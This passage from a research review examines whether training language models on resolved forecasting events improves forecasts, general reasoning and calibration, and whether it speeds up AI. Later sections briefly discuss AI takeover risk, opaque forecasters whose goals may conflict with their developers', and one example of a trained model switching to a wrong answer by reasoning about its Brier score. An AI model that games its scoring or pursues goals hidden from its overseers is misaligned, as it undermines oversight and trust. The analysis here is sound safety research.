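The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Not all AI entrants forecast well, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

In the separate Metaculus Cup of summer 2026, two AI systems, including Mantic's, finished ahead of all 600 or more human entrants. The order at the top changed a good deal. A leaderboard from 20 August in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows an AI system called laertes first, humans second and third, and Mantic fifth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now considers them close.

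It isn't publicly known whether either winning system used a model trained on resolved events. Mantic had such models by March, so its entry may have included one. The entry can't have been the agent from the November post, whose underlying model has a knowledge cutoff of 15 September 2026, after the summer competition. The Cup therefore shows how good AI forecasting has become, but its results can't be credited to this kind of training.

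Rapid general progress also makes some of the comparisons with trained models less impressive. Afifi and colleagues' trained model nearly tied Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost a year old when they published the result. Levy argues in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* that a few thousand dollars of training improves forecasts more than the two years of general progress from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Levy's 100 test questions are weak evidence for such a strong claim, but the tournament record doesn't refute it, because the AI entrants improved their research tools as well as their models.

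A more informative experiment would be to train a leading closed model on resolved events and give it the best research tools, which none of the runs described here did. The closest evidence is from March, when Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts from various models. The best combination had two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was hardly more accurate than the best of the others, but it improved the combined forecast because its errors differed from theirs.

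### Do the gains level off?

Training on a fixed bundle of evidence seems to level off. Mantic kept training gpt-oss-120b after it reached 45.8, but the score stopped improving. A version without prepared research or the tools for describing scenarios gained only 3 points instead of 7, and never reached the score that the untrained model achieved with both. In Levy's early runs, which also used prepared summaries, longer training and stronger starting models helped until performance reached a ceiling that depended on how much information the summaries contained.

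Chandak and colleagues found that adding retrieved passages improved accuracy up to about five passages, but adding more didn't help. All the passages dated from at least a month before the outcome, so more of them could add little recent news.

Levy saw no sign of a ceiling on performance once the model could search for itself. The evidence is a chart of Brier score against money spent, in which the score improves faster as spending rises. Levy attributes this partly to training becoming cheaper over time and partly to better tools and training questions, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of more training. To save money, training allowed only three tool calls per forecast, but the model still made good use of ten when tested.

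More training questions help, but the size of the gain varies. Turtel and colleagues improved their Brier score by only 0.009 when they used eleven times as many questions and combined seven forecasts. In the Thinking Machines tutorial, GLM-5.3 gained 0.046 in its first pass through the questions and 0.006 in its second. Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar pattern. A second pass reuses the same outcomes, so this slowdown is weak evidence of how much new questions would add.

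Access to good information can matter more than training. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, Brier scores improved by 0.055 to 0.075 for the leading models and by about 0.04 for their own model, trained or not. They describe these gains as several times larger than any training effect they measured. Training did make their agent search less, from 3.8 attempts per question to 2.25. The team interprets this as discipline, since the untrained model often repeated searches that had returned nothing. It could also be that the filtered web contained so little useful information that searching rarely earned a reward.

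Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be. Nobody knows exactly where that limit lies, but the trained models haven't reached it, since market prices are more accurate on the same questions. On the Polymarket events that Ye and colleagues used, the market typically assigned 2.1 times as much probability to the actual outcome as GLM-4.5-Air did before training, and 1.5 times as much as it did afterwards.

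## Does the training improve reasoning on anything else?

Training on resolved events seems to make a model's stated confidence more reliable on some unrelated tests. Only one team has reported this, and training on ordinary questions with known answers may have the same effect. There is no good evidence yet that training on resolved events makes a model better at solving problems outside forecasting.

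### What would count as transfer

A trained model can score higher on an unrelated test without reasoning better. It may report its confidence more accurately, put its answer in the format the grading program requires, or finish before it reaches its length limit. Convincing evidence of transfer would be a higher share of correct answers on tasks such as chemistry problems, debugging or long planning exercises, with no news articles provided.

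Formatting alone can greatly change a benchmark score. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-14B-Base that had learned mathematics by imitation, and it scored 0.0% on a science benchmark where the untrained model scored 42.2%. It probably failed to give an answer in the expected form within the 4,096 tokens allowed, since mathematics practice can't have erased everything it knew about science. Further training that fixed only this fault would raise the score by about 42 points without improving the model's reasoning.

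Chandak and colleagues point out that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and update its beliefs correctly, and they suggest that larger training runs may improve these abilities. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs the same abilities, so there is reason to hope that the training would also help with tasks other than forecasting.

Cheng's team explained mathematics training with the theory that training makes the rewarded strategies more common on questions the model treats as similar. This suggests that practice at forecasting would help most with tasks that involve weighing incomplete evidence. Such practice could do harm if the model started weighing sources on a question that needs an equation. Researchers who tested the model only on mathematics might therefore see the harm and miss the benefit.

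### Better calibration on other benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from OpenForecaster8B, which Chandak and colleagues trained on news questions. They tested it, without giving it any articles, on SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). Its calibration improved on all three. None of these tests involves predicting the future, so the model apparently learned something about its own reliability that also applies outside the news.

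In an appendix, the team compares accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but in the abstract and conclusion they claim only that calibration generalizes. *Curating the Future*, the later version of the paper, also reports generalization only for calibration in its abstract. A clear gain in accuracy on those benchmarks would have been more impressive, so the team would probably have put it in the abstract.

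Better calibration can be useful even if accuracy stays the same, but it doesn't necessarily help users tell which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions, gets 20 right and states 80% confidence every time. Training it to state 20% every time would correct its calibration, but its right and wrong answers would still have the same stated confidence.

Suppose instead that training teaches the model to separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. It gives 60% confidence to 25 answers, of which 15 are right, and about 7% to the other 75, of which 5 are right. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". The model then gives 15 right answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 20 right and 80 wrong. It has no more knowledge than before, but it misleads people much less often. A workshop version of their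 paper reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA.

Calibration might also improve accuracy on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. If it recognized and corrected half of its mistakes, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the whole task 60% of the time. The three benchmarks can't show whether this happens, because each question requires a single answer that the model can't correct later.

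### Would ordinary questions teach the same thing?

The adapted Brier score works for any question with a checkable answer, not only forecasts. Chandak and colleagues note that Damani, Puri and colleagues used the same reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) to train models on short-answer questions in other fields. That training improved calibration, including on kinds of question not in the training set, without reducing accuracy.

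The calibration gains on SimpleQA and the other benchmarks may therefore come from the reward rather than from the forecasting questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't train a second model on ordinary questions with the same reward, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. If ordinary questions work as well, they are the better choice for improving calibration, because they don't expire when a new model comes out and nobody has to hide later news from the model.

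Forecasting involves a kind of uncertainty that factual questions lack. Learning one fact would settle a model's doubt about the capital of Burkina Faso, but the model could read everything available and still be unsure who will win an election. Practice with this kind of uncertainty could help a model judge whether a drug trial or a research project will succeed. Researchers could test this by training one model on forecasting and another on factual questions, then comparing them on such judgments.

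### Signs that the skill is narrow

Improvements don't always carry over, even to other kinds of forecasting questions. When Chandak and colleagues compared question formats, training on yes/no questions barely improved free-text forecasts, and training on free-text questions didn't improve yes/no forecasts.

The final training set had about 52,000 free-text questions and 2,000 yes/no questions. Random mixing would have put fewer than ten yes/no questions in each batch of 256, so the team trained on the yes/no questions separately at the end, and found this crucial for good yes/no forecasts. Part of the difficulty may be in expressing a judgement in the required format, in which case the judgement itself could carry over better than the scores suggest. Still, a skill that doesn't reliably carry over between two kinds of news question is unlikely to help much with a subject like chemistry.

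The evidence on logical consistency is also weaker than it first appeared. The main text of the paper reports the 44% fall in inconsistency, but the detailed table in the revised version puts it at 15%, as does *OpenForecaster*, the team's own summary of the work. The results also vary widely between rules:

| Rule | Change in violations after training |
|---|---|
| The chance that two events both happen fits their separate chances | −75% |
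| If one event implies another, the second is at least as likely | −67% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | −33% |
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | +46% |

The last rule is the simplest, and the model broke it more badly after training. This is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning about probability.

The source of the questions also matters. Levy found that training on prices from busy markets generalized poorly to other questions. *OpenForecaster* gives a related warning about ProphetArena, a forecasting benchmark in which 81% of the questions are about sport. A model trained on such a collection would probably learn rules of thumb about sport. The documentation for *cournot-cold-8b*, a small forecasting model from Laplace AI Research, also reports cases where the model's skill did not transfer to questions from other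 venues.

Some improvements in forecasting scores come from good tactics. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus and others, describes an autumn 2025 survey of AI systems that examined what set the winners apart from each other. The strongest factor, with a correlation of 0.48, was capping forecasts within fixed limits. Capping protects against the occasional disastrous score, but it takes one line of code and no insight into events. Training can teach similar tactics. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, the trained model reasons about the Brier score and switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

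### Does forecasting ability follow from general ability?

General improvements in language models have made them better forecasters even without special training. Lee and colleagues describe summer 2024 results from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. Early models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo had Brier scores above 0.2. GPT-4o scored 0.133 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.122, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

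The scores correlated strongly with estimates of the computing power used in pretraining. They also correlated with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that general progress directly improves forecasting.

This is a good reason to expect better general models to forecast better, but it doesn't show whether practice at forecasting makes a model better at anything else. Forecasting could be a good measure of general ability without being a good way to train it, just as vocabulary tests predict school results fairly well even though memorizing word lists does little to improve a pupil's physics.

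Direct training can also help a model outscore a more generally capable one at forecasting. In Levy's thesis, models forecast from short news summaries and were scored against market prices with the log score, where higher is better. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. Trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored about the same as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't reason better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general, so its lead must reflect something more specific to the task. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did, which suggests that general ability matters more when models have more evidence to use.

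*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* provides evidence on the reverse question, whether general research skill produces good forecasts. It trained Qwen3 models to imitate 50,000 examples of a stronger model at work. In one version, every example was a general research task that involved finding facts across many web pages. In two others, forecasting examples replaced about 11,000 or 12,000 of these. The models then forecast 246 ForecastBench questions that resolved in May 2026. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

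| Training examples | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General research only | 0.434 | 0.437 |
| Some forecasting, with unrestricted search | 0.317 | 0.256 |
| Some forecasting, with search limited to earlier pages | 0.255 | 0.200 |

The models trained only on general research scored far worse than 0.250, the score for always answering 50%, so they must often have been confident and wrong. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. Research skill alone was not enough to forecast well, although much of the gap may be due to overconfidence, which is relatively easy to correct.

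The same experiment replaced part of a fixed training set with forecasting examples but evaluated the models only on forecasting, so it doesn't show whether those examples made them better or worse at ordinary research. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the easiest questions in FutureX after training with date-limited search, scoring 77.1 in May against 80.7 after training on general research alone, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. The paper suggests that searching widely brings in irrelevant material when a question needs little information.

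### Why gains in Qwen models need care

If a Qwen model's mathematics score rises after training on resolved events, the events may have had nothing to do with the gain. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but gave rewards at random. Its score on the MATH500 benchmark still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards mostly failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

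Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but training on them can still make a model's existing habits more frequent. This model sometimes writes computer code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. It did this much more often as training went on, and its answers are more often correct when it does.

The experiments by Yin and colleagues show a milder version of the same problem. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on chat requests improved its mathematics about as much as training it on mathematics questions did. Its MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to between 77.6% and 81.0%, whatever the training questions were.

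These gains reflect better reasoning, not just better formatting. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while only 1.8% of answers before training had correct reasoning but the wrong format. But an eight-point rise on MATH500 after forecasting practice would be no larger than the gain this model made from training on chat requests.

The risk is greatest for models with no earlier reinforcement learning, such as the Llama model that Chandak and colleagues trained. Their version of Qwen3-8B had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so it probably had fewer easy gains left.

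### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would train several copies of one model with the same total computing power, changing only part of the training material. Four versions would separate the main explanations:

| Training material | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and code only | How good the model becomes without anything new |
| Mathematics, code and resolved events | Whether adding events helps |
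| Mathematics, code and factual questions with stated confidence | Whether practice at calibration is enough |
| Mathematics, code and resolved events with shuffled outcomes | Whether the real outcomes matter |

If the version trained on real outcomes solved more unrelated problems than the other three, that would be strong evidence that training on real outcomes improves general reasoning. If it only matched the version trained on factual questions, developers could get the same benefit for less money. If it only matched the shuffled version, the gain would come from reading news articles and practising a new kind of task, not from the outcomes.

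*Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes separate reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics, code and science. Training on code gave the best coding scores but carried over to other subjects much less than training on mathematics did. Training on science, with a language model marking the answers, brought no meaningful improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Training on a new subject can therefore fail to improve scores even on tests of that subject, and the quality of the marking may be one reason.

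Shuffling the answers works better with yes/no questions than with free-text ones. If the program swapped free-text answers, "Yulia Svyrydenko" might become the recorded answer to a question about the next head of Procter & Gamble. Every sensible attempt would be wrong, and the model would learn to answer "Unknown". With yes/no questions, if 40% of the real answers are "yes", the shuffled ones keep that share, and a model does best by predicting 40% every time, for a Brier score of 0.24. It can still learn the format and the base rate, but not how evidence relates to outcomes.

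A forecasting question with its articles can take up to 4,096 tokens in Chandak and colleagues' set-up, far more than most mathematics problems. A fair comparison would therefore give the mathematics-only model more problems, so that both models train with the same computing power.

The tests should vary in how close they are to forecasting. Several benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used would be suitable. MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts, is fairly close. HEAD-QA, which contains questions from health-care exams, is further away, and contest mathematics is further still. The tests should also include long tasks with many steps, because better calibration could improve results there.

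Chance could easily hide a small effect. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the score of a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. In Levy's arithmetic experiment with random outcomes, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If that figure applied here, detecting a difference of about four points would take three runs of each version, and detecting a difference of two points would take about 13.

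Chandak and colleagues used about 1,000 H100 GPU hours for their final training run and about 20,000 for the whole project. At that rate, three runs of each of the four versions would take about 12,000 GPU hours. Repeating the experiment with a model from another family, to check that the result isn't specific to Qwen, would double that to 24,000, about a fifth more than the original project used.

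## Would this reward supply speed up AI in general, and does that count against building it?

Some people want good AI forecasters to exist before much more powerful AI does, so that governments and companies can use them to prepare. But if training on resolved events improves reasoning in general, it may also make the more powerful AI arrive sooner. How much this matters depends on whether the training improves reasoning outside forecasting, whether the leading laboratories would do it anyway, and whether published methods and datasets add much to what those laboratories already have.

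### The case for early forecasters

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, recommends building AI forecasting systems now. It argues that even a small head start could matter because AI is changing so fast. A forecaster that is ready three months before a new danger appears is much more useful than one ready three months after.

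In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden makes a related case for improving AI's ability to understand the world, through forecasting and policy analysis, faster than its ability to build new technology. Few powerful people want an AI takeover, so Finnveden thinks one would most likely happen because people misjudged the risk. Finnveden's estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

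These benefits depend on people believing the forecasts. Alexander calls AI forecasters "a straight win", yet rejected their answer on a question of personal importance. Two of them put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what the forecasters do well. That may be right, because training events mostly resolve within months, and Finnveden expects forecasts more than a year ahead to rely on human feedback, since there will be no outcomes to train on. Many of the most important questions for planning around AI look that far ahead.

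### The objection and its main reply

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider the objection that speeding up an AI application might bring forward AI powerful enough to transform society, and so reduce the chance of handling it well. They reply that the effect is probably tiny for something like automated negotiation, which is far from the core of AI research. Such a project might speed AI up by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing skilled people away from other AI work. If an application contributes to general AI progress, they would weigh the benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be with more time.

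Forecasting resembles negotiation in this respect if the training improves only forecasts. If it improves reasoning in general, time could be lost. Suppose that large-scale training on resolved events would bring general progress forward by two months, that there is a 20% chance that the leading laboratories wouldn't do it unprompted, and that there is a 25% chance that publication would then persuade them. The expected speed-up is 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.1 months, or about three days. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, the speed-up is zero if the training doesn't transfer, if the laboratories were certain to do it on the same timetable anyway, or if publication wouldn't influence them.

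If laboratories would do this work anyway, good forecasters would arrive at about the same time without the project, which also weakens the case for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that market forces can leave a project like this with little effect, and suggest choosing applications that the market neglects. Forecasting is probably not one of these, since traders will pay for it. Anyone who argues that laboratories would do the work anyway therefore needs to point to some other benefit, such as forecasts that the public can use and check.

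### How much would general progress gain?

The only team to report gains outside forecasting found better calibration, not better problem-solving. Better calibration might even make powerful AI safer. In a forum post, Hua worries that an early advanced AI could be overconfident and build something dangerous that it had judged safe, but doubts that skill at forecasting would make a model well calibrated about its own work. One commenter replied that researchers working on general capabilities may fix overconfidence anyway.

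If the training did improve problem-solving, it could speed up AI considerably, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress. Tillman (2026) thinks that long chains of reasoning, mostly trained with RLVR, have probably sped up general progress. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers and concluded that creating training tasks had become a key bottleneck, although METR observed no such bottleneck when it reviewed Anthropic. A large new supply of useful tasks would therefore be valuable to at least some developers.

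Forecasting could also speed up AI research even if the skill doesn't transfer to other tasks. Lee and colleagues hope to build forecasting skills into AI scientists, and they cite the project whose model picked the better of two research ideas 77% of the time. Given 100 such pairs, a laboratory that tested only the predicted winners would run 100 experiments instead of 200 and still test the better idea in about 77 pairs, compared with about 50 if it chose at random. A developer who worries about acceleration can leave questions about AI research out of the training set, probably without making forecasts of elections or wars much worse.

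### What the leading laboratories are doing

AI laboratories already use forecasting to advertise their models. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed the model predicting the winner of baseball's World Series (Fortune, 2025). Grok 4 gave the Los Angeles Dodgers the best chance, at 21.6%. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, later promoted the model's score on the FutureX benchmark and called the ability to predict the future the best measure of intelligence.

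There are also signs of interest in the training itself. Lee and three colleagues call for large-scale training on events, and two of the four work at Google DeepMind, although they took part only as advisers. Thinking Machines, which develops AI models and sells a training service, teaches its customers how to train a forecaster.

None of this shows that a leading laboratory trains its main models on resolved events. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, the general models behind the best tournament results had not been explicitly trained in forecasting. They included Gemini 3 and GPT-5, so the remark is little evidence about newer models. In the 2026 essay, Levy also inferred from the slow improvement of laboratories' models at forecasting that the laboratories weren't yet training them on resolved events. Both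 are outsiders' guesses. Levy notes in the earlier thesis that the large laboratories keep their advances in reinforcement learning secret, and Epoch AI describes the market for training tasks as largely hidden.

Even if the laboratories had not started by March, they have good reasons to. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, people probably already want to invest in better forecasting, and they should be more willing to use powerful forecasters because their track records will be easy to see. Alexander thinks forecasting start-ups have little protection from larger companies and expects those companies to copy them. The leading laboratories will probably train on resolved events once they believe it helps, regardless of what outsiders publish.

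### What publication adds

The published training runs were very cheap. The table estimates their computing costs, assuming an H100, a chip widely used to train AI, rents for $3 an hour.

| Work | H100 hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's thesis, one model of up to 7 billion parameters | 2–3 | $6–9 |
| Levy's thesis, one 14-billion-parameter model | 48 | $144 |
| Chandak and colleagues, final run | 1,000 | $3,000 |
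| Chandak and colleagues, whole project | 20,000 | $60,000 |

These sums are small for a leading laboratory. SemiAnalysis reports that more than 35 companies sell training environments, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites for its agents to practise on, often for about $20,000 each. Three copies at that price would cost as much as all the computing for Chandak and colleagues' project.

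Publishing a method mainly saves other groups trial and error. About 19,000 of the project's 20,000 hours went on work other than the final run, and Levy needed another six months after the thesis to find a method that worked well. Specific lessons, such as removing answers from the questions and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, could save a university group most of its budget. A large laboratory can afford to rediscover them, so publication helps small groups more than the companies that the objection is mainly about.

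Published questions are even less useful to the leading laboratories because they expire as newer models come out, though the program that writes them stays useful for longer.

### Is a forecaster safer than an agent?

Levy argues in a 2026 essay that this training would make AI safer. Laboratories are turning their models into agents that act for people, which Levy considers riskier than models that answer questions. Levy thinks they are doing this partly because nobody has had a good reward for true answers to hard questions, and forecasting supplies one. In Levy's view, a superhuman forecaster that returned only a probability could still solve most of our problems, though perhaps more slowly than an agent, and would be less likely to kill us. It would do nothing but read before answering, and its training would have rewarded the simple goal of predicting correctly. Levy adds that it would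 still have to be isolated from outside systems.

This describes the early forecasters better than the newest ones. Levy's later model learned to search, read web pages and write code, as did the agent that Ye and colleagues trained. In March, Mantic listed searching during training as a possible next step, and it had done this by November. These systems use their tools mostly to read, which does little to the outside world. But planning a search, deciding when to stop and writing code to test an idea are skills that a general agent needs. Anyone who has the trained model can also connect it to an email account or a bank.

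A forecaster without tools can also guide action. Suppose a company asks for its chance of keeping a major customer under each of three plans, and the answers are 40%, 55% and 70%. A short program could choose the third plan and carry it out, making the forecaster part of an agent. Levy included training questions about personal decisions, such as whether someone will regret a choice, which suit this use. Having a person review each plan adds some protection, but less if the reviewer always picks the plan with the highest probability.

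A bare probability is also hard to check. Finnveden's example is an AI trained to predict the stock market, which might develop powerful ways of understanding the world while its developer sees only the predicted prices. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer building agents from existing models and a visible set of steps to training them end to end, because people can then more easily follow what the agents do. They also suspect that rewarding behaviour directly is more likely to give a system goals that conflict with its developer's.

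The design closest to Levy's safe forecaster gives the model a fixed bundle of articles and no tools. Levy gave up that design because its accuracy levelled off, so developers may have to accept worse forecasts in return for safety.

### What a developer can publish or build

A developer who wants better forecasts but worries about acceleration has several options.

| Option | Main benefit | Likely effect on general AI progress | Main drawback |
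|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the data, code and model | Others can check and reuse the work | Small, unless the training transfers | Nobody can take it back |
| Publish evaluations only | Users learn which forecasters to trust | Small, though tests also become targets | Doesn't itself improve any forecaster |
| Train a narrow forecaster | Cheap forecasts | Very small if the method stays private | General models may soon overtake it |
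| Improve the tools around existing models | Better forecasts without new training | Small, though other agents may use the tools | The next models may not need them |

Chandak and colleagues published everything, which let Ye and colleagues test the method on an agent with search tools. They found that it made the agent search less, a weakness that outsiders would have had trouble finding if the method had been secret.

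Forethought suggests that groups with little money but good incentives should focus on public evaluations, which can cost less than building forecasters and press larger companies to build good ones. However, a program that writes and resolves test questions can also write training questions, as Finnveden points out when recommending work on such programs. A group can limit this training use by releasing only a small test, such as the 330 questions in *FutureSim*, which are far too few for a long training run.

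Lightning Rod's Foresight v3, a narrow forecasting model, runs on a single GPU. The company reports that it scores close to the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, with Gemini slightly ahead. Training a model this small adds little to what the leading laboratories can do. It could become obsolete quickly, although a low price per forecast could keep it useful after larger models overtake it.

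Better tools have the strongest public record so far. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that a good forecasting scaffold helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Improving these tools and publishing small evaluations looks like the best choice for a group that mainly wants better decisions soon, because neither requires training a more capable model.

Finnveden makes a similar distinction between projects. Tests of very long-range forecasting would need models trained mostly on artificial text, so that they knew nothing about the past century. Finnveden doesn't recommend working on how to train models on such text, because that work would be very useful for AI capabilities and capabilities researchers will explore it anyway.

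The hardest case is a large experiment on whether training on resolved events improves general problem-solving. A clear failure would remove most of the objection, so publishing it would do little harm. A clear success would give laboratories a reason to spend heavily on this training, which cheap recipes and old questions don't. A group running the experiment should therefore decide before starting how much of a positive result it would publish.
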